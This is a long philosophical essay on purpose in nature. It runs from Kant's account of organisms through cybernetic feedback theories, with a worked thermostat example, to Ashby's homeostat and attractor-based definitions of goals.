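In section 75, Kant claims that human beings, with the minds they have, can judge organisms to be possible only by conceiving of a cause that acts by design. He refuses to claim that organisms actually are possible only through such a cause. He therefore doesn't simply hold that there are purposes without a designer, but he doesn't conclude that a designer exists either. He asks whether even the most complete study of purposes in nature would prove that there is an intelligent being behind nature, and answers "No".

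Kant accepts that we can't conceive of any cause for organisms other than a designer, but says this may only be a fact about us. Paley, by contrast, later inferred a maker because he could conceive of no other source of order. Kant also warns against using a designer as a scientific explanation. If we infer a purposive cause from the purposive form of organisms, and then explain the form by that cause, we are "only mocking Reason with words".

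Kant argues that the limitation could come from how human understanding works. We start from general concepts, which leave the particular case open. Someone who knows only what a leaf is, for example, can't deduce that holly leaves have spines. We explain a material whole by showing how it results from its parts and their forces. This kind of explanation doesn't fit a whole that determines what its own parts will be. The nearest we can get is to think of someone who has the whole in mind and makes the parts to suit it, which is the idea of a purpose.

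Kant asks us to imagine an "intuitive" understanding that starts from the whole. It would see directly why the parts have to be as they are, without needing to think of anyone planning them. Such an understanding might find that the mechanism of nature was enough to produce organisms. Kant claims only that this idea contains no contradiction, not that any being has such an understanding. This is enough to show that what we are forced to think about organisms may not be true of them.

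In the middle of this argument, in the book's most famous sentence, Kant says it is absurd for human beings to hope that "another Newton" will one day make the production of a blade of grass comprehensible by natural laws that no design has ordered. This is a claim about what we can understand, though out of context it looks like a claim that grass could not arise without design. Kant leaves open how grass came about. He immediately asks how we could know that nature's mechanism does not contain a hidden and sufficient ground for organisms, and suggests it would be presumptuous to claim that it doesn't.

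It is still a bold claim. Two sections later, Kant extends it to any finite reason of the same quality as ours, "however much it may surpass it in degree", so a cleverer scientist would do no better. This is hard to accept, since he infers a permanent limit from a description of how we explain things, and scientists can find new ways to do so.

The German biologist Ernst Haeckel thought the new Newton had arrived. As Gambarotto and Nahas report, Haeckel held that natural selection was the only thing Kant had lacked, and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later said that Darwin had solved Kant's problem. Whether they were right depends on why Kant thought mechanical causes could not explain organisms, and Kant's readers disagree about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

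Many commentators think the obstacle to explaining organisms mechanically is self-production, because the parts of an organism, unlike those of a machine, can't exist independently of the whole. If so, Darwin did not remove the obstacle, since natural selection works on things that already grow and reproduce. Ginsborg disagrees, because watches are also inexplicable in the relevant sense, as nothing in the nature of brass makes it form itself into gears. On her reading, the problem is how matter came to have an arrangement that its general laws do not account for, and natural selection is at least the right kind of answer. Kant was willing to let one species develop from another, which suggests that evolution after the first organisms would have troubled him less than their origin.

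### A research tool or a fact about organisms

Gambarotto and Nahas divide Kant's modern followers into two groups. On the heuristic reading, thinking about purposes helps biologists find mechanical explanations, but the purposes are not part of what they discover. On the naturalistic reading, organisms really do have intrinsic purposes, and science should explain how.

The heuristic reading has clear support in the text. In section 78, Kant calls purposes "a heuristic principle for investigating the particular laws of nature", and says they do not make the origin of organisms any easier to understand. He also observes that people who dissect plants and animals assume that nothing in them is in vain. He thinks they could no more give up this rule than physicists could give up the rule that nothing happens by chance. In Breitenbach's example, we first regard a tree's leaves as contributing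 to its survival, and then investigate the causal link between photosynthesis in the leaves and the energy that the whole tree uses.

But Kant says we can't do without purposes, as we could if they were only a research aid. Breitenbach finds two roles for them in Kant's book. They guide research into organisms, and they allow us to think of something as an organism in the first place. Gambarotto and Nahas reply that anyone who makes the second, stronger claim today has to explain where the necessity comes from. It could come from Kant's whole theory of reason, which few scientists would accept, or from a fact about human psychology, which would need evidence. Dropping the necessity makes the view more plausible, but no longer distinctively Kantian.

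Huneman (2017), in *Kant's Concept of Organism Revisited*, applies the regulative view to a current dispute. Some biologists explain organisms mainly by adaptation through natural selection, and others by the way bodies develop. Huneman argues that Kant's two conditions allow both explanations, because the condition about the whole corresponds to adaptation and the condition about mutual production corresponds to development. Gambarotto and Nahas object that development is only one of the ways Kant's tree produces itself, and that Huneman's version leaves out how the parts continually maintain one another.

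Supporters of the naturalistic reading can point to section 65, where Kant says that organisms "first afford objective reality to the concept of a purpose of nature". They can also point out that leaves keep a tree's trunk alive whether or not anyone is studying them, so the difference between a tree and a watch does not lie only in how we look at them. The German philosopher Friedrich Schelling concluded in 1797 that organisms appear purposive because they are purposive.

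Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, make a similar case from modern biology. They call Kant's position "unstable" and argue that science can now move beyond it. They rely on the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which describes a cell as a chemical network that keeps remaking itself inside a membrane. Some later theorists have replaced this with closure of constraints, in which the structures that channel an organism's processes depend on one another for their upkeep.

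The main obstacle to treating this as Kant's own view is section 74, where he says that nobody can establish the objective reality of a natural purpose and that, for all we know, the concept is empty. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about objective reality in section 65. Perhaps he means that experience shows us things that require the concept, but not how such things are possible. The mutual dependence of leaves and trunk could then be a fact, and it would remain an open question whether any purpose is involved.

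In *Believing in organisms*, González defends a position between the two camps. González argues that Kant denies we could ever prove that all material things come about by mechanical laws alone, whereas many readers think Kant expected such laws to explain all apparently purposive activity in the end. On González's reading, this denial leaves room for belief that internally purposive things exist in nature, where "belief" has the technical sense of a firm commitment that a person has good reason to make even though the evidence falls short of knowledge. This position goes further than treating purposes as a research tool, but it does not give the naturalists the scientific explanation they want.

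The heuristic reading is closer to what Kant wrote about the status of purposes. Whether he was right depends largely on the definition he started from. According to Gambarotto and Nahas, he followed earlier German philosophers in taking a purpose to be something intended. Among them was Christian Wolff, who coined the word "teleology" in 1728. Given that definition, there can't be a purpose without a mind, so Kant could say at most that it is as if trees had purposes. The naturalists keep his description of the tree but drop the definition, so they have to explain why parts that produce one another have a purpose when water that falls as rain, runs to the sea and evaporates to form rain again apparently has none.

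## Feedback as an explanation of purpose

Kant followed a tradition in which a purpose was something intended. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, instead defined purpose by what an object does, so that the same test would apply to a cat and a torpedo. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that the project did not succeed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

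Devices that work this way are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on their history, opens with a report from 1624 that the inventor Cornelis Drebbel had a furnace that could keep its fire at any desired heat. The new step in 1943 was to describe animals and people in the same terms as such machines. Wiener later called this field cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

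### Why a torpedo is purposeful and a clock is not

Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside what an object is made of and looked only at its input and output, meaning how events outside change the object and how the object changes its surroundings. They then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions, each of which splits one side of the division before it:

| What they divided | On one side | On the other |
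|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | Active: the object supplies the energy, as a torpedo does | Passive: the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone |
| Active behaviour | Purposeful: we can interpret it as directed to a goal | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Purposeful behaviour | With feedback: signals from the goal correct the movement on the way | Without feedback: a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast to correct |
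| Behaviour with feedback | Predictive: a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be | Non-predictive: an amoeba simply follows a source |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo's goal, for example, is to reach the ship. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but thought that voluntary action showed purpose to be real. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to drink, and the muscle contractions follow automatically.

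Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected as untenable the common view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands turn without heading for any final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but it can just as well be fired at random. By contrast, reaching a goal is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

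A machine can be "intrinsically purposeful", as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the term, without having a purpose of its own. A target-seeking torpedo steers itself, but it was the navy that wanted the ship sunk. The torpedo's purpose is therefore extrinsic, as a clock's is, and the difference between them is that the torpedo corrects its own course.

The correction comes from negative feedback. Positive feedback adds to the signal that produced it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Negative feedback opposes the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", reasoning that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. Their own classification, however, includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests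 that they used "feedback" in two ways, since a signal from the fly sets off the frog's strike, whereas signals from the ship keep correcting the torpedo's course. But a signal that only starts a movement does not correct an error. The claim is easier to defend if limited to behaviour that an object adjusts as it goes, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called "teleological".

This account is appealing partly because it also explains one way purposeful behaviour can fail. If a machine corrects its aim in steps, and each correction is two and a half times the error, an error of 1 degree to the left becomes 1.5 degrees to the right, then 2.25 to the left, then about 3.4 to the right, until the machine misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain beneath the main hemispheres. Such a patient sits normally, but when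 he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also thought they could make teleology respectable again. Scientists had rejected it mainly because it seemed to need a cause that came later than its effect, as if the sinking of a ship steered the torpedo that sank it. A torpedo guided by feedback responds to the sound reaching it now, so its steering has the same explanation whether or not the ship sinks.

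### A thermostat with numbers

A simple model of a heated room shows how much of this feedback explains. Let *T* be the temperature indoors, in degrees Celsius, and suppose it changes each hour at the rate

0.1 × (outside temperature − *T*) + 0.9 × (20 − *T*)

The first term is heat leaking through the walls, which is faster the colder it is outside. The second is the heater, which works harder the further the room is below the set point of 20. (A heater can't cool a room, so the model only applies below 20 degrees.)

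The room's temperature settles where the heat supplied by the heater equals the heat lost through the walls. When it is 10 degrees outside, this happens at 19 degrees, where the room loses 0.9 degrees an hour and the heater supplies the same amount. If the outside temperature then falls to 0, the room cools, which raises the heater's output until the two balance again at 18 degrees, with each at 1.8 degrees an hour.

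Suppose the thermostat is disconnected and the heater stays at the power that kept the room at 19 degrees. When the cold spell comes, the heater still supplies 0.9 degrees an hour, which is only enough to keep the room 9 degrees warmer than the street.

| Outside | With the thermostat | With the heater fixed | With no heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| 0 | 18 | 9 | 0 |

A fall of 10 degrees outside therefore cools the room by 1 degree with feedback and by 10 without it. Feedback also speeds recovery. If someone opens a window and the room cools by a few degrees, it regains half the lost temperature within about 42 minutes of the window being shut with the thermostat, compared with about seven hours with the fixed heater.

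Feedback explains why the room stays warm in weather nobody foresaw. The heater doubled its output without anyone watching the thermometer, and the thermostat has no concept of a warm room.

The feedback does not explain the number 20. If we replace it with 25 in the formula, the room settles at 23.5 degrees when it is 10 outside, and the mechanism works equally well. Somebody who understood the walls, the sensor and the heater perfectly would still need to look at the dial to know which temperature the room would approach, and would need to find out who turned the dial to explain why it was set there.

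### Taylor's objection that the definition covers too much

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions covered almost anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever other objects moved around it, as a parked car would when traffic passes. This is a weak objection on its own, because the parked car supplies no energy and so counts as passive.

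His example of a pendulum is more troublesome. A gust of wind pushes it aside, and it swings until it comes to rest at its lowest point. Taylor restated negative feedback as occurring when the effects of a thing's behaviour act back on it to oppose that behaviour. A pendulum seems to fit this, since the further it swings, the harder gravity pulls it back.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. They nevertheless changed the classification. According to Nahas, they allowed that purposeful behaviour can be passive, such as the movement of a compass needle or of a roulette wheel weighted on one side. They also held that purposefulness comes in degrees. Their new position is consistent, but they could no longer exclude the pendulum because its energy comes from outside, since the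 compass needle's does too.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered this well with an example, reported in Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), of a weapon that hunts down people its designer never meant it to harm. Whatever its designer intended, we can find out what the weapon is pursuing by moving its possible targets about and watching what it follows. Similarly, a thermostat with a misprinted dial may work towards 22 when the householder sets it to 20.

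The example of the weapon shows that a designer's intention doesn't determine what a machine pursues. The machine's goal still has something to do with people, because the designer's mistake helps explain why the weapon hunts the wrong victims.

In a later rejoinder, Taylor proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He allowed both to be tacit. A man who sits down, for example, may believe the chair will hold him without having thought about it. These requirements exclude the pendulum and the torpedo, but they probably exclude the swimming bacterium too, unless we let "belief" mean little more than a disposition to act.

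### Looking for something that does not exist

If signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour, it is hard to see how anything could search for what isn't there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this objection to cybernetic theories from 1959 onwards. Chemists can spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist and so can't send them signals. His best-known example is a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse for its behaviour to be correlated with.

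We can't identify the cat's goal with whatever its behaviour usually leads to, because this cat may never have caught anything, and crouching is compatible with many goals. A natural repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it would chase and catch one that appeared, but Tugby explains why this doesn't work as it stands. Suppose that the owner would put down some salmon, which the cat prefers, at the moment the mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Scheffler noted the opposite problem, that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream placed within reach, yet it isn't crouching there for cream.

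We could add the condition that nothing distracts the cat or changes its goal, but then we would be using the idea of a goal to define a goal. Listing every possible distraction would avoid the circularity, but the list would be endless. Tugby compares this to the long and so far unsuccessful attempt to define fragility by what a glass would do if someone struck it. He suspects that being directed at a goal is a real property of some systems, one that explains what they would do but can't be reduced to it.

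Another way to repair the feedback account is to locate the goal inside the system. On this view, a feedback device compares its input with an internal representation of the target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby traces the view to the philosopher Frederick Adams, among others.

In the worked example, the room never reaches 20 degrees in either kind of weather, so no 20-degree room exists to send signals. The thermostat receives a signal from the actual room and compares it with its setting. The phrase "signals from the goal" suits a torpedo, whose target makes a noise, but it does not describe feedback in general well.

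Tugby objects that a thermostat has nothing like a mind and so can't literally represent anything. He adds that the power to represent absent things may itself be a kind of goal-directedness, in which case the explanation is circular. For the thermostat, we don't need the word "represent". It is enough that the device has a part whose physical position determines which temperature the heater works towards. It seems likely that the cat's brain contains something similar, with one state for mice and another for cream, but we would have to learn this from people who study cats, since it doesn't follow from the theory of feedback.

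### Nagel's attempt to exclude the marble

Ernest Nagel did not want to count things like Taylor's pendulum, or the marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl, as goal-directed, because then nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would qualify and the term would be useless for telling systems apart. He proposed that the controlling variables of a goal-directed system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

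His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weights on arms that a steam engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the arms fly outwards and close a valve, which lets in less steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine's speed no longer limits how far the arms spread, so the two are related only because people connected them. With the marble, by contrast, the laws of mechanics relate the force that displaces it to the force that brings it back.

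In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau found it unclear which variables Nagel meant, so he tried six versions of the condition. Some counted things that plainly have no goals as goal-directed. Others excluded things that do have goals, such as the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

| What the system must have | Why it fails |
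|---|---|
| Two independent variables of any kind | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, since warmth changes its length and gravity does not set the warmth |
| Two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| Two independent restoring forces that work in coordination | The blood system fails, since kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| A disturbing force independent of the restoring force | Most goal-directed systems fail, since they match one force to the other |
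| The same, apart from any match that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, since the match ends if we shatter the bowl |
| No simple, direct link between disturbance and response | A pendulum passes if we attach enough gadgets to it |

Nagel reached the fifth version in answer to his critics, and it comes closest to what he says about the governor. Bedau's reply about the shattered bowl is fair, since the shape of the bowl matters to the marble just as the linkage matters to the engine. But he passes over the fact that the governor has a part that registers the engine's speed and uses it to control a separate supply of steam, while no part of the bowl does anything similar. As Tugby notes, we can exclude marbles and pendulums simply by requiring a negative feedback mechanism of this kind.

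Such a mechanism also makes a new kind of error possible. If someone puts a candle under the thermostat, the sensor warms up, the heater turns down and the room goes cold. The thermostat is still working towards 20 degrees, but on false information. An obstacle can stop a marble from reaching the bottom of the bowl, but the marble can't make this kind of error because it has no sensor.

This solution conflicts with the aim of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), which was to identify purpose without looking inside. A room with no heater could have one thin wall adjoining a huge cavern that always stays at 20 degrees. If heat crosses that wall at a rate of 0.9 × (20 − *T*), the room's temperature follows exactly the same formula as the heated room's. It settles at 19 and 18 degrees in the same weather as the heated room does, and recovers just as quickly from an open window. Nobody could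 use a record of indoor and outdoor temperatures to tell the two rooms apart. Finding out which one contains a feedback device requires looking for the sensor and the heater, or interfering with them.

### Jonas and Bedau on what is at stake

The thermostat has a sensor and a set point, but whether the room is warm makes no difference to it. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this his main objection to cybernetics in 1953. He distinguished between having a purpose and serving one. The torpedo serves its crew's purpose and has no concern of its own about hitting the ship. An animal that hunts does have a concern about catching its prey, because it will starve if it keeps failing.

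Nahas places Jonas among several European philosophers who complained that cybernetics had left out the agent, the individual that is the source of the goals and benefits from reaching them. He adds his own argument that extrinsic purposes can't be the only kind, because an extrinsic purpose depends on somebody who already has purposes. He is right, but human makers and users are enough to supply the purposes of machines, so the argument leaves open whether bacteria have purposes of their own.

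Rosenblueth and Wiener had described an example that tests Jonas's distinction. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their question about a car that follows a man along a road to run him down: what important difference does it make to our analysis whether a person or a set of sensors and controls is driving? It makes no difference to the man as he works out which way the car will turn next, but it matters a great deal to a court. A human driver may want him dead, whereas if a mechanism is steering, the court will look for whoever set it on him. Feedback explains the pursuit in both cases but doesn't identify who wanted the man dead.

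Jonas needs an account of what it is to have a stake in an outcome, and he can't simply equate it with the survival of the individual. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, but few people would conclude that spawning is not their goal. For the same reason, we can't conclude that a torpedo has no stake in hitting the ship just because success destroys it.

Bedau argues, without appealing to feeling, that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl is no good to anyone or anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor's regulation of an engine is good for the people who use the engine. By "good for" he means more than "helps to keep in existence". A steady flow of water sustains the whirlpool over a bath drain, but he denies that it is good for the whirlpool. Water is good for a plant, although the plant takes no interest in it,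 because a plant can be better or worse off.

To support this, Bedau imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The creature stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. He also imagines people who put a marble and bowl on a surface to check whether the surface is steady. The marble moves just as it did before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, so he concludes that the benefit makes at least part of the difference. Complexity alone would not be enough, because a solar system can have many moving parts but no goals.

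The example shows that a benefit can give the marble a function, but not that a benefit makes something goal-directed, because the creature was already keeping its balance and the surveyors were already measuring. Some behaviour also seems to be goal-directed, in the broad sense, without benefiting anyone. An insect that flies into a flame steers towards the light, and Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon pursues its unintended victims although this is of no use to the designer, the victims or the weapon.

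Bedau's proposal better explains whose goal it is. The governor benefits the engine's users, and the woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker. On this account, the thermostat's purpose is extrinsic, whereas the woodpecker may have a purpose of its own. The proposal still has to explain why a plant can be better or worse off and a whirlpool can't. Bedau says this would take a theory of value, which he doesn't provide. Others, such as Barandiaran and Rama in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard of better and worse in the way living things maintain themselves.

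### Where set points come from

Feedback partly answers the old worry about how there can be purpose without a mind. A thermostat uses a strip of metal and a switch to keep working towards an end as conditions change, which Paley could not imagine anything but intelligence making possible. No mind inside or outside the device has to guide it while it works. The same is true of animals, in so far as they work by feedback.

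A mind may still have been needed to set the device up. In this case, a householder chose the 20 degrees. Another device could do that job, such as a timer that lowers the set point to 16 at night, but then somebody has to program the timer. Adding more controllers only moves the choice back, like the links in Paley's hanging chain, unless a target eventually comes from something other than a person or a controller with its own target. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that altered its own connections until it became stable, but he had decided beforehand what would count as stable.

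The human body keeps itself at about 37°C by sweating, shivering and changing the flow of blood to the skin. During a fever it raises the target without anyone outside the body adjusting it. Feedback explains how the body holds its temperature near 37°C, but the same mechanisms could have held it near 30°C. We need a different kind of explanation for why the target is 37°C, and a designer is only one candidate.

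## Whether a system can organise itself towards a goal

If a system could arrive at a target such as 37°C through its own workings, nobody would have to choose one. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, claimed that no machine can organise itself, but also that every isolated machine obeying fixed laws will eventually produce forms adapted to their surroundings. These claims seem to conflict. He used "machine" to mean anything whose present state and input together determine its next state, so an animal could be one too.

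### Why no machine can change its own rule

The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that Ashby used "organisation" in an unusual sense, to mean the rule that takes a system from each state to the next. To organise itself, a system would have to change this rule.

Suppose a machine has five states. In states 1, 2 and 3 it follows rule A, which moves it up one state at a time. When it reaches state 4 it switches to rule B, which takes it to state 5 and keeps it there. One fixed list covers everything the machine does (1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 5, 5 → 5), even though it seems to change its own rule at state 4.

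An input could also change the rule, as when a householder turns a thermostat's dial, but then the change comes from outside. If we count the householder as part of the system, the larger system has a single fixed rule again.

This argument comes from Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). In *More on self-organisation varieties*, Berrisford (2017) quotes passages that show how much Ashby was denying. Ashby found it "perfectly straightforward" that separate parts can join up by themselves, but he ruled out a machine that changes its own way of behaving from bad to good. He wrote that a machine can appear to do this only when it works together with a second machine.

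Fifteen years earlier, Ashby had introduced the term "self-organizing" for what looks like the opposite purpose. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, he wanted to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) explains how a machine can seem to do this when an observer leaves out a variable.

A toy car drives forwards until its bumper hits a wall, which flips a lever and puts the car into reverse. An observer who records only the car's position will see it move sometimes left and sometimes right from the same spot, as if its rule had changed. Recording the lever as well shows that each combination of position and lever setting always leads to the same next one. Ashby concluded that people who call living things determinate and people who call them capable of spontaneous change can both be right, because the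 first group is talking about all the variables and the second only about the ones it observes. His papers of 1947 and 1962 therefore agree on what happens in such a change but use different names for it.

### Selection by settling down

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes Ashby on the second claim, that any isolated system with unchanging laws "will develop organisms that are adapted to their environments". His argument starts from equilibria, meaning states that a system stays in once it reaches them. Most states are not equilibria, so a system that moves to an equilibrium leaves many states behind and keeps a few. Ashby called this selection "in the purely objective sense that it rejects some states", and it doesn't require anyone to do the selecting.

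The two claims are compatible because the first is about the rule and the second is about the states. The five-state machine can't change its rule, but it ends in state 5 wherever it starts. If a state of the whole system includes everything in some region, a fixed rule could lead from a state with no organism to a state with one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* reports that Ashby came to apply the term "self-organizing system" to an organism and its environment together, rather than to the organism alone.

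A larger example shows how much selection a fixed rule can do. Suppose a system has 100 states, and each state's successor is picked once, at random, from all 100. Some states will share a successor, and others will have no predecessor, so the system can never return to them. If the system could have started in any state, then on average about 63 states are still possible after one step, 47 after two and 37 after three. Eventually only about 12 remain, in loops that the system never leaves.

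The figure of 12 comes from adding up the loops of each length. A state is on a loop of *k* states if the first *k* − 1 steps from it all lead to new states and the next step leads back to it. In a system with *N* states, the expected number of states on such loops is

(1 − 1/*N*) × (1 − 2/*N*) × … × (1 − (*k* − 1)/*N*)

or simply 1 when *k* is 1. For large *N* this is close to e^(−*k*²/2*N*), and adding it up over every *k* gives about √(π*N*/2). The larger the system, the smaller the share of its states that recur:

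| States | States that recur | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 125 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,253 | 0.13% |

Under a reversible rule, every state has exactly one predecessor, so all 100 states recur and the system does not select among them.

Shalizi objects to Ashby that many physical systems do not settle. His example is chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which are frictionless mechanical systems whose motion is very sensitive to how they start. They can pass through nearly all the states open to them.

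The objection is damaging because Ashby's claim is about isolated systems, and the laws of classical mechanics are reversible for any isolated system. A marble comes to rest in a bowl because it warms the bowl and the air. If we could record every molecule, we would find that marbles released from different places had left different traces in their surroundings, so no two histories had merged. Ashby's claim therefore fits systems that give off heat, as all organisms do, better than it fits isolated ones.

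Settling is also much weaker than adaptation. The 12 states that survive a random rule need not contain anything with parts that work together. They are adapted only in the sense that the rule does not remove them, as is a pebble on a beach. Ashby's idea allows for this in Shalizi's version, in which every deterministic system evolves its "own sort of life and intelligence, possibly in the zero degree".

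Shalizi also quotes a 1960 summary in which Ashby went further. Where parts of a large system can settle separately, Ashby expected the forms that last to have components that co-ordinate to defend against disturbance. Forms that lead to more copies of themselves would be especially resistant, and if the disturbances changed from one generation to the next, forms that could learn would be more resistant still. All this may be true of matter as we know it, but it depends on the rule, and counting states does not establish it.

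### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat to test his reasoning on a real machine. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A magnet's angle from its central position controls the current its unit sends to the other three, and the currents a unit receives turn its magnet. Each connection has a direction and a strength, and these settings determine whether the magnets return to the centre after a push or swing away from it faster and faster.

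When a magnet swings to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps through its positions, each of which gives the connections different values. The switch stops when the magnet comes back. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

In a test with one unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the magnet ran away from the centre, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches moved, and the machine settled again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, because the new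 settings worked only with the fibre in place.

Ashby called such a system "ultrastable" and compared it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wings the wrong way round, it keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would then change the homeostat's settings until one levelled the plane, assuming it found one in time.

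The homeostat is consistent with both of Ashby's claims. One fixed rule covers all eight of its variables, which are four magnet angles and four switch positions. Somebody watching only the magnets sees their behaviour change from bad to good, but the switches cause the change. Jeffrey Goldstein stresses in an introduction to Ashby's 1962 paper that the novelty comes from the random resetting of the switches, not from an innate power of self-change. The switches are outside the magnets but inside the machine, and they have no mind. Ashby's first claim therefore implies only that whatever reorganises a part must lie outside that part, not that self-organisation needs a designer.

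The homeostat did have a designer. Ashby chose which quantities it would keep within limits, where the limits were and what would happen when a magnet reached them. He did not choose the settings that restored stability, or need to know them. He estimated that a designer must make at least a thousand correct adjustments to stabilise an ordinary system of a thousand variables, but need specify only about six things for an ultrastable one. An editor introducing Ashby (1956), a paper on amplifying intelligence, argues that producing possible answers is easy and selecting the right ones is hard, so a machine that does the selecting could be more intelligent than its designer. Such a machine would still select by its designer's standard if it worked like the homeostat.

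Random resetting is hopelessly slow if all the parts of a system must reach workable settings at the same time. If each of 100 parts has an even chance of landing on a workable setting in each trial, the chance that they all do so in the same trial is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If each part can keep a workable setting while the others go on changing, all 100 reach one in about eight trials on average. Ashby recognised this problem and concluded that an adaptive system must contain many variables that can stay constant for a while as others change.

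Ashby thought that animals learn by ultrastability, and saw a simple form of it in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When the biologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of carmine grains at one, it bent aside, then briefly reversed the beating of its hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. *Stentor* only partly resembles the homeostat, because it usually goes through its responses in the same order, whereas the homeostat's settings are random. Ashby also had to assume that the animal changes its behaviour before conditions become fatal. He could set the homeostat's limits himself, but ultrastability does not explain how *Stentor* came to have suitable ones.

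*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) argues that ultrastable systems reorganise to preserve internal norms, and that this brings Ashby's view close to that of some people who think organisms have intrinsic purposes. But Ashby's homeostat is ultrastable, and Ashby chose the norm it preserves, so a system can have an internal norm that is not its own.

### Whether every attractor is a goal

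An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system moves from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin. Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium. In physics, equilibrium is a condition that lasts without any flow of energy or matter, so the proposal excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which needs no energy to stay there. Inside the basin, the system automatically compensates for disturbances, which accounts for both persistence and plasticity.

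Heylighen argues that attractors of this kind tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) use a mathematical theory of such networks to work out when they can maintain themselves. Roughly, the reactions must produce only kinds of molecule that are already in the network, and must replace each kind at least as fast as they use it up.

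A very small network shows how this could produce a target. Suppose a tank contains only molecules of types A and B, and an outside source of energy keeps two reactions going. When a B meets an A, it turns the A into another B, and each B eventually decays into an A. Let *a* and *b* be the percentages of the two types, and suppose B forms at the rate 0.05*ab* and decays at the rate *b*. The two rates are equal when *a* is 20. B forms faster than it decays when *a* is above 20, and more slowly when *a* is below 20. So if something turns part of the B into A, the tank returns to 20% A and 80% B. If it turns all of the B into A, the tank has left the basin and stays at 100% A.

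The 20 in this example comes from how fast the two reactions run, whereas a householder chose the thermostat's 20. So a system can keep returning to a definite value that no mind chose, though it is less clear that this value is a goal.

Some far-from-equilibrium attractors pass Heylighen's test but are plainly not goals. A candle flame is one example, and ventricular fibrillation is another. In fibrillation, the muscle of the heart's lower chambers quivers instead of pumping. The quivering uses energy and sustains itself, often until an electric shock restores the normal beat. It passes the test about as well as the normal beat does, but nobody thinks it is a goal of the patient or of the heart.

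The attractor can also differ from the target. With its thermostat set to 20 degrees, the heated room settled at 19 or 18, depending on the weather. Either the goal is the set point rather than the attractor, or the goal dropped by a degree when the weather changed. The room warmed by a cavern is a further problem for equating goals with attractors, because it has the same attractor without any thermostat.

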